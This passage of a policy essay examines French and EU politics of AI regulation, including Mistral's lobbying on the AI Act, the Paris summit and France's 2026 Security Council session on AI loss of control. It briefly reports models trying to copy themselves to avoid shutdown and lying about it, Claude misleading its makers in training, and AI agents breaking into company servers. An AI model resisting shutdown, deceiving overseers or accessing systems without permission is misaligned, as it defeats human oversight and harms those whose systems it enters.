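Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It kept the tiers that France had opposed but dropped most of what Parliament had wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory says negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations, such as the checks on fundamental rights, and kept a set of transparency rules for ordinary models. France kept objecting until early February, when the member states' ambassadors approved the text. Parliament voted for it on 13 March 2024 and ministers on 21 May.

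| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for all developers | Reduce risks to rights, check data for bias, limit environmental impact | Publish a model card | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | No separate tier based on computing power | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
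| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

The upper tier is the part of the Act closest to extinction concern. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had seven billion parameters. If one assumes two trillion tokens of training text, it needed roughly

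6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

operations, about 120 times fewer than the threshold. When the negotiators finished, GPT-4 was the only model in the world that met it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

On this evidence, the third step of the capture argument failed in December 2023. The heaviest duties fell on the leading American developer, and developers of open-weight models below the threshold were exempted from some of the paperwork. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

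Smaller companies will get closer to the threshold as training gets cheaper. Suppose a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs two euros an hour to rent. Reaching 10²⁵ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about seven million chip-hours, and costs around 14 million euros. That excludes salaries and failed attempts, but a well-funded start-up can afford that much. The Commission can raise the threshold as costs fall. If it doesn't, the rule will apply to companies much smaller than OpenAI.

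Even if the Commission keeps the threshold high, there is still a worry that a challenger will face a new cost just as it gets close enough to compete seriously with the leaders. By then, though, it will have far more money than it started with. In May 2026 Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry that Mistral was spending a billion euros a year on research and development (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Even ten million euros of compliance costs would be one per cent of that.

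### Cédric O, before and after

Cédric O advised President Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy. He advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, throughout the dispute over foundation models.

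His critics thought he had changed his mind about regulation when he changed jobs. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him as saying at a technology conference in New York in 2022, while still in office, that "we need more regulation". He was prepared to accept different rules in the United States and the EU to get it. A year later he helped organise the open letter against the Act.

Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, raised the criticism in the French Senate on 20 December 2023. According to the official summary of the debates (Sénat, 2023), she asked how a former minister who had gone to work for a private company could sit on a committee advising the state on AI. She accused him of weakening the European rules and of being the best advocate of the American giants, since American investors held a large share of Mistral.

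The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, answered that a rigorous independent authority already polices conflicts of interest among former ministers. He rejected the claim that private interests had dictated France's position. He said France had listened to everyone and wanted to get ahead in AI to free itself from the American technology giants. Morin-Desailly replied that O had not declared Mistral to that authority, and every group except the president's applauded her.

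Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the authority had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government or hold shares in technology companies, and cites reports that his Mistral shares had earned him 23 million euros. The French state also had a financial interest in Mistral, which gave it a reason to listen to the company even without a former minister working there. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in Mistral's first two funding rounds. Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* complains that the bank did not disclose how much it put in.

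O gave his account under oath on 13 May 2026 to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records him saying that the Act was broadly satisfactory at first. After what he called Elon Musk's letter on the systemic risks of AI (the pause letter of March 2023), he said, the Commission "woke up" and decided that it urgently had to regulate large models. He said this was the first time Europe had regulated a technology and not its uses. He borrowed the engineer Luc Julia's example of the hammer, which no law regulates, although hitting someone with one is illegal.

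Cyrielle Chatelain, the Green deputy who was leading the questioning, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike.

Her reply was about online platforms' algorithms, but it also identifies what O's analogy leaves out. People worried about loss of control think that a sufficiently capable model might act in ways its user never chose. If they are right, regulating uses won't be enough, because the dangerous behaviour could appear in a harmless use. Otherwise, O had a good point about wasted effort when he said that it made no sense to impose the same duties on a model whether it studied clouds for the weather service or recommended cat videos. Whether the analogy works depends on this technical question, but O treated the pause letter as the cause of a bad rule and never said whether its warning was true.

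His history is partly right. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act publicly answered the pause letter and promised rules for very powerful AI. So the letter did influence the debate, and critics who say that extinction concern shaped European law can cite this. But the member states had written their section on general-purpose AI before the letter, and Parliament, not the Commission, pushed hardest for duties on foundation models. ChatGPT would surely have put the subject on the agenda even without the letter.

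O also told the deputies that the provisions he objects to arrived in September 2023. The tier based on computing power did emerge that autumn. But Parliament had voted for its proposed duties for foundation models in June, and O had helped organise the open letter against Parliament's text before the summer holidays.

He also said, wrongly, that developers whose models pass the threshold must ask for authorisation. They have to notify the Commission and then carry out the extra duties, but they need no licence. The difference matters for the capture argument because a licensing authority can keep a newcomer out by not answering, while a notification needs no answer. When Chatelain asked which articles caused problems, O couldn't remember.

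O denied that he had changed sides. He said that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (by one iota), and offered to send the deputies his past statements. The New York quotation is weaker evidence against him than his critics suggest, because a person can want strict rules for risky uses and oppose rules for models as such, and O said that he still did. He also regretted that the EU was postponing duties for high-risk AI, including products for children. That regret deserves some weight because it went against his own interest, since he now ran a company that sold such products and would have to obey those duties.

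His argument about small companies is less convincing. He said the threshold was a problem for young companies but not for Mistral, because Mistral had raised a lot of money, and he wondered whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act. Yet the Act had already been in force for almost two years, and earlier in the same hearing he had marvelled that LeCun had just raised a billion euros in a few weeks for a new start-up with only an idea.

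### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, two weeks before Parliament's final vote, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest 15 million euros and offer Mistral's models through Azure, its cloud service. Throughout the previous autumn, Mistral had told ministers that strict rules would kill European companies and leave the continent dependent on American ones, so the announcement embarrassed Mistral's allies.

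MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* showed that Mistral had been negotiating its deal with Microsoft while it lobbied "fiercely" for looser rules. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had asked whether the deal was already in preparation during the talks on the Act. He said many people involved in those talks had noticed that Microsoft, Google and others lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

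The overlap in time is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that Mistral was a front. Mistral had obvious reasons of its own to want light rules, and it needed a distributor because it was a young company with a good model but few salespeople. Microsoft could have lobbied less once Mistral, which was more popular in Paris, was making the same case, and the two companies would not have needed a secret agreement for that.

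The investment was small, since Mistral was worth about two billion euros at the time and 15 million would have bought less than one per cent of it. Jacobin (2024) also calls the sum tiny beside Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but places it in a pattern that has undone European hopes before. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the magazine that the partnership was a symptom of the "huge structural concentration" in technology. Euronews (2025) reports a study in which ten of twelve AI start-ups relied on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. This is a problem for LeCun's account of how competition disappears, because the market can concentrate without any safety law if start-ups depend on large technology companies for computing power and customers.

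Some of the evidence on whether Mistral's lobbying changed the law is unusually direct. Stanislas Polu, who founded the French AI company Dust, attended a dinner with Macron at the Élysée along with people from Mistral. He later wrote on Twitter that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. Mistral was still tiny, and barely two months old, when it met the head of the Commission's digital department. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, and the German government adopted that position.

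But Italy signed the joint paper too, and it had no company like Mistral or Aleph Alpha to protect. The French state also pursued interests in the Act unrelated to start-ups. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Csernatoni (2025) attributes the national security exemption mainly to a coalition of member states led by France. Paris would probably have favoured lighter rules for a national champion even if Cédric O had not lobbied for them. Mistral's access to the government more plausibly affected how hard France fought, and on which clauses, than which side it took.

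### Did the firms that warned of extinction want strict rules?

In public, yes. In Brussels, the evidence mostly says otherwise.

Altman is the clearest example. In the same month that he asked the Senate to introduce licences and signed the statement on extinction, he said in London that OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Social Europe says that companies generally called on lawmakers to regulate AI but in private "fiercely resisted" any rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), based on internal documents, also finds that large technology companies pushed to limit such rules, with the support of major member states.

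The pattern continued after the Act passed. The law left the details of general-purpose model duties to a code of practice, and large companies pressed the Commission to weaken it, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory study reported in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Euronews, 2025). The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission opposing the code. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl compared the "Digital Omnibus", the Commission's plans for loosening digital laws, with the companies' lobbying positions and found a close match (analysis carried in *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and the match could also mean that the Commission and the companies reached similar views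 separately. Still, nothing in this record looks like a campaign for strict European rules.

"Big Tech" is also a wider group than the people LeCun accused. According to figures in SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than 35 million euros on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That list includes LeCun's own employer, Meta, whose leaders didn't sign the extinction statement. When the code of practice appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed because the final version was easy to comply with. But signing a voluntary code is at least consistent with what they say in public, and Meta's refusal is consistent with what LeCun had said.

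LeCun's version of the charge therefore fits the AI Act badly. On his account, frightened lawmakers write heavy rules that companies secretly welcome, but the companies fought the rules and got lighter ones. Kayser-Bril's diversion argument, that extinction talk helps companies escape rules about existing harms, fits better. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen was pushing to water down much of the Act a few months after she had repeated the warning. He is right that the duties on bias and rights disappeared while a tier for systemic risk survived. But the people who removed those duties, in the joint paper and in the talks, did so on grounds of competitiveness and hardly needed talk of extinction to make their case.

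LeCun and Kayser-Bril can't both be right about the same law. Whether extinction talk is supposed to be a trick to get strict rules or weak ones, the opposite outcome counts against the charge. A critic who accepts either outcome as proof of capture isn't testing the charge.

Companies can also shape rules in their own favour without frightening anyone, though, and the best-documented French case is Mistral's. A former minister advised the company, he and its chief executive sat on the government's committee, the state was a shareholder, and the chief executive called the law manageable. Mistral sought lighter rules, so it raised no barrier against newcomers, and many people in France thought its success was in the national interest, but the suspicion that LeCun directs at Amodei still applies to it.

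Mistral now also stands to gain from public spending. In his testimony of May 2026, Mensch described European regulation as heavier and asked for concentrated public purchasing of European AI and reserved energy capacity, so that European companies turn French electricity into computing. Comte and Crofts (2026) report that he had met the EU's competition commissioner in February to argue that access to "sufficient electricity" and "quality data" was essential to competition. These policies may be sensible. Mensch says he founded Mistral to counter an emerging oligopoly, and the state might need to help if Europe is to have any competitor. But concentrated purchasing would benefit Mistral, which is valued at 12 billion euros, more than a new start-up in Paris.

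Asked about military uses, Mensch also told the deputies that a company has no legitimacy to define its own ethical framework and should work within a democratically legitimate one. This is a good principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the self-regulation that France had defended in 2023 on behalf of companies like his.

### The laws that OpenAI and Anthropic support

American state law is a closer test of LeCun's prediction, because some companies did ask for binding rules there. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but only after the legislature had amended it. Anthropic then endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. That law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its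 heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

So Anthropic, the company most closely associated with concern about extinction, did support regulation, as the first two steps of the capture argument predict. The third step fails again, because SB 53's main duties don't apply to a start-up with 20 million dollars in revenue. The law mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing, so it added little burden for Anthropic while obliging competitors to do the same. Whether that is capture or an honest attempt to stop others cutting corners depends on whether the practices reduce danger, which is again the technical question.

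The three men LeCun named, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, went further in the summer of 2026. Within five weeks, each published a detailed proposal for regulating the most powerful models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July. All three want outsiders to test these models before release.

- Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a release from its first day.
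- Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman proposes an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries, and uses access to markets and frontier models as leverage.

These proposals match LeCun's 2023 accusation much better than anything the companies did in Brussels. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but companies don't need its approval to release one. Amodei's proposed agency could block a newcomer's model before release. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder.

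The executives had another reason to want a formal process. The Trump administration had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the alternative to formal regulation was ad hoc intervention. A company whose release has just been held up that way would prefer published rules even if it had no competitors. All three proposals apply to a small class of very powerful models, which should spare most start-ups, though it is unclear what would happen to an open-weight developer that caught up with the leaders.

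Hassabis's proposal needs the closest scrutiny for regulatory capture, because whoever pays for a regulator usually gets a say in how it works. Altman's should worry a French government more. All three men want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, but under Altman's plan countries as well as companies would seek certification from a forum led by Washington, and a refusal could cut off their access to American models. Mistral could hire enough lawyers to deal with an expensive safety test, but it would have much less influence over a forum that could decide whether France itself met the standard.

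## What French officials said, from the Paris summit to the UN Security Council

Long before Altman proposed a forum that would certify countries, French ministers had to tell parliament what they would do about the risk of losing control of AI. Most of the answers came from Jean-Noël Barrot, who was digital minister when the pause letter and the statement on extinction appeared in 2023, and foreign minister when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

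### Barrot as digital minister

He was at first sceptical of the technology itself. On 20 February 2023 he told France Info radio that ChatGPT was a fascinating tool but, for now, only "an approximate parrot" that summarised what was on the internet, according to a Spanish agency report in Diario de Los Andes, *ChatGPT, un loro aproximado para el responsable francés de Transición Digital*.

Early that April, two weeks after the pause letter, the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac asked Barrot in the National Assembly whether the government had a strategy for AI. Barrot listed 1.5 billion euros of spending, four research institutes and 600 companies. Saulignac then revealed that ChatGPT had written the question, and pointed out that it had left out security, freedom, democracy and the threats to civilisation. He thought the pause was illusory because private groups had no interest in slowing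 down, and he wanted France to press the large democracies to set up a regulator quickly. Barrot replied that Europe would soon have a law that banned some uses of AI, allowed others after audits, and allowed the rest outright. Valérie Rabault, another Socialist, shouted "Don't give a robot's answer to a robot's question!", according to the Assembly's record.

She had a point. A law about uses says little about a system that does something nobody asked for.

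A similar exchange followed in June, a week after the statement on extinction. Jean-François Portarrieu, a deputy from a party allied with the president, warned of considerable risks "if we lose control". According to the Assemblée nationale record, Barrot answered that France has an "ardent obligation" to develop its own generative models, and that the technology must not end up in the hands of powerful private interests on which Europe would depend. Barrot responded to a question about control over machines by discussing control over companies, but the question was vague. Portarrieu's examples were opaque algorithms that affect people's access to credit, jobs and information, and he didn't mention extinction.

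Barrot had made the same argument between the two exchanges, at a business breakfast club's debate on digital sovereignty that April. Wavestone's *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023) summarises his view that ChatGPT draws on its designers' vision of the world, and that France and Europe therefore needed models that could represent the French language and culture. He was claiming that American systems carry American values, but he did not claim that the fear of those systems is American.

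Deputies who put the question in writing fared no better. In June 2023, Jean-Philippe Ardouin, a member of Macron's party, submitted *Dérives potentielles de l'intelligence artificielle et de ChatGPT*. He quoted the pause letter's warning about systems that not even their creators can reliably control, and asked what the government would do. The Assembly flagged the question to the government that October, but it was still unanswered when it lapsed at the end of his mandate in June 2024. Emmanuelle Ménard, an independent, waited eleven months for a reply to *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle*. In April 2024 the government told her that AI aroused "legitimate fears", then discussed jobs, children and ethics committees. It left out extinction, which is understandable because Ménard had asked about jobs and a chatbot that gave a child appalling advice. The government's handling of the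 two questions suggests that loss of control was a low priority for ministers, but not that they had a theory about where the fear came from.

In autumn 2023, Britain was preparing its AI summit at Bletchley. In Le Monde's *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA* (2023), Alexandre Piquard noted that the British approach matched the language of the industry's giants, including the term "frontier models". Dragoş Tudorache, who was steering the AI Act through the European Parliament, told the newspaper that large companies had an interest in talking about distant existential risks. Yann LeCun said the debate was premature until someone built a system nearly as intelligent as a cat. Barrot made neither criticism. He decided to attend the summit and considered the British work on extreme risks complementary to the AI Act.

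France signed the declaration at Bletchley. Computer Weekly reported that Bruno Le Maire, then finance minister, called the meeting "timely, useful" and a very positive achievement for Rishi Sunak. The compliment proves little, because ministers are usually polite about their hosts and France was about to host a summit itself. Still, a government that thought the whole subject was imported from California could easily have said so, or sent someone more junior.

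### Where America came into it

Officials tied the subject to the United States most directly in the AI commission's report of March 2024. According to Pouget, the commission attacked an American rule that required providers of computing power to report foreigners who trained powerful models. It saw the rule as a way to slow foreign AI, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination.

He adds that Washington had imposed reporting requirements on American AI companies too, which apparently didn't impress the commission. The rule could serve American power even if the danger behind it were real, just as an export ban on nuclear equipment can protect both the world and the country that already has it. So the commission had a reason to oppose the rule whatever it thought of the risk.

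In July 2024, Pouget thought France would have to do more than deny the British and American account. Public and expert opinion both favoured caution, and France was subject to a European law that covered loss of control. He also expected other countries to wonder whether French talk of openness was a way to protect French companies. France had seven months before the Paris summit to produce a better response. The task fell largely to Anne Bouverot, the commission's co-chair and Macron's envoy for the summit.

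### Bouverot and the question of evidence

Bouverot knows AI better than most diplomats. She earned a doctorate in it at the École normale supérieure in the early 1990s, but decided that the technology wouldn't affect society any time soon and went into telecommunications. She now jokes about how wrong that prediction was.

Shortly before the summit, she told TIME magazine why the programme did not mention AI escaping human control: "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said the British summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when "there was a bit of a science fiction moment". In her opening address she spoke of exaggerated fears. She said the worldwide discussion had already moved on, and did not claim credit for the change of mood.

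She was arguing that the fear lacks evidence, and gently ridiculing it. If she associated it with any place, it was Bletchley Park, but she mainly associated it with late 2023, when people were new to chatbots and inclined to believe anything about them.

Two experiments published in December 2024, two months before the summit, bear on her claim about the evidence. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, put several models in a fictional situation where someone was about to shut them down. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server. The attempts failed, and the models sometimes lied when researchers asked what they had been doing. In the other, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research found that a version of Claude strategically misled its makers during training.

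"No evidence" is therefore too strong, and may lead an official to suppose that people had looked and found nothing. Researchers had seen models try to resist shutdown, which the programme left out. Bouverot could reply that the situations were artificial and that no model came near to succeeding, which would have been reasonable in February 2025. But that reply supports only the narrower conclusion that models had not shown they could resist shutdown successfully. The experiments still gave some evidence of a tendency to try.

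She also said she wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed. But scientists disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, according to Yoshua Bengio's international report, which had come out twelve days before the summit opened and had a French official on its advisory panel. Acting only on consensus means treating a risk that half the experts take seriously as if none of them did. Bengio argued instead for the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a severe danger before the science is settled.

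French officials can't easily dismiss that argument as foreign, because France wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005. The clause covers environmental damage that would be serious and irreversible, even if it is scientifically uncertain. It doesn't cover AI, and many French economists and industrialists have long opposed it. But a French official who demands proof before discussing an irreversible harm is departing from a principle that French law already applies to the environment.

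Bouverot did worry about some of AI's dangers. In a later interview with the news site Context, she warned that AI could worsen what social media already does to children, and mentioned self-esteem and suicide. Hospital records already document such harms. Her position was fairly consistent in that she wanted to talk about what people could already observe.

### The Paris summit

Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, but France called its own the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair. The organisers placed safety under trust, one of five themes. The others were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend all of them.

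"We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," Bouverot said in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025). She planned a new foundation to pay for public datasets, for example in languages that AI companies neglect. Half its money would come from governments, and the rest would be split between industry and philanthropy. A coalition would measure how much energy and water AI consumes. She didn't want new safety pledges from companies, because there were already "quite a lot". Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul the year before to identify and manage severe risks, and the Paris summit was meant to make the existing promises fit together better.

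About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text did not adequately address national security, while Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. France had accused both governments of exaggerating the danger, but they now disagreed with each other about it, and the American government was more dismissive than Bouverot.

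The summit had serious defenders. The Nobel-winning economist Acemoglu (2025) found its discussions "like a breath of fresh air" at a time when Silicon Valley and the American government were calling for acceleration. He liked that people were asking what society wanted from AI. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended the Bletchley summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic", and Margaret Mitchell, the chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that concern about existential risk had drowned out many other concerns. The Kenyan or Indonesian government may care more about whether AI works in its country's languages than about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and the Paris summit gave such governments more to discuss.

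Georgetown professor MacCarthy (2025) went further in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, describing the summit's lasting result as a chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all". Acemoglu's praise and MacCarthy's support different programmes. A summit can discuss work and language without dropping loss of control, and with five themes and parallel sessions, the organisers had room for one more panel. Leaving it out was a choice about the subject itself and can't be explained by the wish for a wider agenda.

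Critics focused on that choice. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, complained that the meeting had "pivoted to boosterism" instead of addressing artificial general intelligence. Stuart Russell suspected that France was telling companies it would not regulate them much. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought the event looked like "a French industry fair". Its business day was held at Station F, a Paris start-up hub, which fit that description. Bengio, a milder critic, supported the aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries and objected only to losing sight of the danger in the process.

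French ministers did talk about another kind of danger. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, warned that AI's value was "very concentrated in the hands of a few players", as The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reported. *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Barrot, by then foreign minister, told the summit that open-source AI might be the only remedy for weak competition, and that the EU's new competition law for digital markets might not be enough. The government's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) called technological domination "the new mother of battles" and said that France could not let others leave it behind. It is difficult to urge a country to develop AI faster while warning that doing so may cause human extinction, so officials had a motive to play down that risk, whatever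 they thought of the evidence.

### INESIA

On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the government announced INESIA, its institute for AI evaluation and security. The institute could look for evidence of AI escaping control, which Bouverot was saying nobody had.

Before the summit, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, from Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank close to business, argued that France lacked an indispensable instrument, an authority to rigorously assess the performance and risks of the most advanced AI systems. INESIA is smaller than the proposed authority. It has no separate legal existence and brings together teams from four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security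 steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for business. Britain had given its equivalent an initial £100 million and the freedom to hire its own researchers.

The choice of steering bodies reflects the state's worries. The defence secretariat deals with hostile states and sabotage, and the business directorate with whether French companies can sell products that people trust. INESIA's remit includes systemic risks to national security, which could cover a model that resists its operators but better fits a foreign intelligence service using an ordinary model to break into a ministry. The institute's name also reflects this focus, since *sécurité* suggests protection from attack, while the French version of Bengio's report uses *sûreté*, which is closer to protection from accidents. The British made the same choice in English two weeks later, when they renamed their AI Safety Institute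 the AI Security Institute.

The institute, INESIA, is still evidence against the idea that the French state regarded the danger as an American fantasy. France had joined the international network of such institutes in November 2024, and officials would not usually assign cybersecurity engineers to measure a risk they considered mere ideology. The government may have thought the danger unproven and wanted its own people to check, but it may just as well have wanted to avoid relying on British or American tests. INESIA could not compel an American company to hand over a model before release, because the Commission's AI Office holds the power over general-purpose models.

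### Barrot in the summer of 2026

Barrot spoke differently after the incidents of July. In late August 2026, he addressed company owners at the Roland-Garros tennis stadium and called for a "discipline" of AI. He said developers should evaluate models before deploying them, monitor them afterwards and report incidents, and that governments should share what they learned. According to KultureGeek's *La France reconnaît que l'Europe "a pris du retard" sur l'IA*, he used the recent incidents to illustrate a scenario in which "the creature would escape its creator". His government's summit had left that scenario off its programme a year and a half earlier.

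In the same speech he admitted that Europe had fallen behind but said it could still catch up, and that it was not condemned to watch a few foreign monopolies, "Chinese or American", take all the profits. He wanted a third way between AI without safeguards and AI under censorship.

He also reassured his audience, a stadium full of employers, that the discipline was not meant to curb innovation or delay its spread. This is a strange promise, because a test before deployment is only useful if a bad result can delay deployment.

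### The Security Council session

France held the monthly rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026. On 23 September, during the week when heads of government gather in New York, Barrot chaired a session on the most advanced AI. The Council had discussed AI more broadly before, including in a high-level debate on 24 September 2025 that DDG's *The United Nations Warns on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. The 2026 session was new in its focus on systems that might escape human control and in its guests.

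France invited four people to speak as experts: Bengio, Altman, Amodei (by video) and Clément Delangue, the French head of Hugging Face. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* and Lautier's *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse* report most of the positions below.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Independent evaluation, official authorisation for the most advanced systems, and legal liability for developers; the race "is not a law of nature" |
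| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common ways to measure capabilities, fast reporting of serious incidents, secure channels between governments and laboratories |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators with the access of a food inspector, agreements against AI-designed biological weapons, a speed limit on AI that improves itself |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | An account of the July attack on his company, as a case for making incidents public |
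| United States (Michael Kratsios) | No new structure of global governance and no brake on AI |
| China (Fu Cong) | No country should have to choose a side; praise for Chinese open models |
| Britain (Ed Miliband) | Governments can't subcontract the protection of citizens; common principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Denmark | Global governance and regulation of large technology companies |
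| Latvia | An informal group of experts to continue the Council's work |
| Greece | The Council should leave technical rules to other bodies; human responsibility for military decisions |

France argued for an international framework and said the world could not leave AI development to a few companies in a handful of countries.

Altman and Amodei talked about much larger dangers than their host did. Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, and Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity, according to Benin Web TV's *À l’ONU, OpenAI et Anthropic alertent sur une IA qui pourrait échapper*. Delangue's evidence was a more modest incident, in which OpenAI's agents ran code on several of his company's servers and reached five datasets connected with their test, but did not alter any other model or dataset, or any software meant for customers.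 This escape was small and well documented, and how far it supports Altman's and Amodei's much larger predictions is a matter of judgment.

The meeting was a briefing, with no vote, resolution or written agreement. Lautier, who writes for a French technology site, thought the two executives were covering themselves morally while giving up little, since they could impose limits on themselves whenever they liked and nobody had ever slowed down. His claim that nobody had slowed down is unfair, because Altman told the Council that OpenAI had already slowed some of its work, and within days the company paused the training of its latest models.

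A binding result was never likely, because the United States has a veto in the Council and its president calls fears about AI a hoax. France still had good reason to raise the issue there. Its permanent seat and veto make the Council one of the few places where Paris and Washington are formally equals. FrenchWeb objects that the list of speakers better reflected where power lies, because it included no EU institution and no expert from a European company that builds comparable models. Mistral's absence can be explained by the fact that the accidents involved OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also meant that the Council saw the danger as something American companies create.

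### What Barrot wrote afterwards

On 30 October 2026 Barrot explained the session in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in Le Grand Continent. He says the reason for the meeting was a series of particularly serious accidents. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, and says that versions of Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. He concludes that such models can act outside the framework their designers planned, and that they are then "a very real threat".

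Calling an event an "accident", as people do in factories and power stations, implies that somebody should have prevented it and that an inspector can find out why nobody did. Barrot can use the word without believing that the machine has a will of its own or accepting anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. He adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident, which is a sound inference given how long some companies had taken to disclose theirs.

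He also complains that the accidents happened even though the companies had committed to making their models more secure. This is awkward for the policy of February 2025, when Bouverot declined to seek new commitments because companies had already made so many. Her government later cited broken commitments as its reason for going to the Security Council.

Barrot may have meant what he said, but his use of "threat" is weak evidence of that. The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so a state that wants to discuss something there has to describe it as one.

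The same day, Barrot took part in a video meeting on controlling advanced AI, organised by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Afterwards he wrote on X that the risks of the newest models no longer belonged to science fiction, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. He called for common rules and ways to enforce them on companies. Bouverot had used "science fiction" for the British summit, and Arthur Mensch for extreme risks as recently as that February. By writing "no longer", Barrot could drop the dismissal without saying it had been wrong.

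### Why the position changed

Circumstances explain some of the change. The incidents came in July, one of the victims was a company that Barrot calls Franco-American, and France took over the presidency of the Security Council two months later. A minister in that position would be tempted to take advantage of it, whatever he believed about superintelligence.

Much of the French position also stayed the same. In June 2023 Barrot said that AI must not leave Europe dependent on powerful private interests, and in September 2026 France said that the world could not leave AI to a few companies in a few countries. International control of OpenAI and Anthropic would serve French sovereignty even if their models always followed instructions. France also lost nothing by proposing such control, since no French company yet builds models as capable as theirs.

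But he could have argued for sovereignty without saying that models themselves were escaping their makers, as he had for three years when he complained about foreign dependence. The argument is also risky for a government that wants to protect a national champion, because a rule that models must pass a test before release would eventually apply to Mistral too. France also gave the floor to Bengio, who wants the most advanced systems to need official authorisation. Three years earlier, Bengio had publicly opposed the French attempt to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. The invitation does not prove that France agrees with him, and Barrot's own list of transparency, evaluation and accountability does not include licences.

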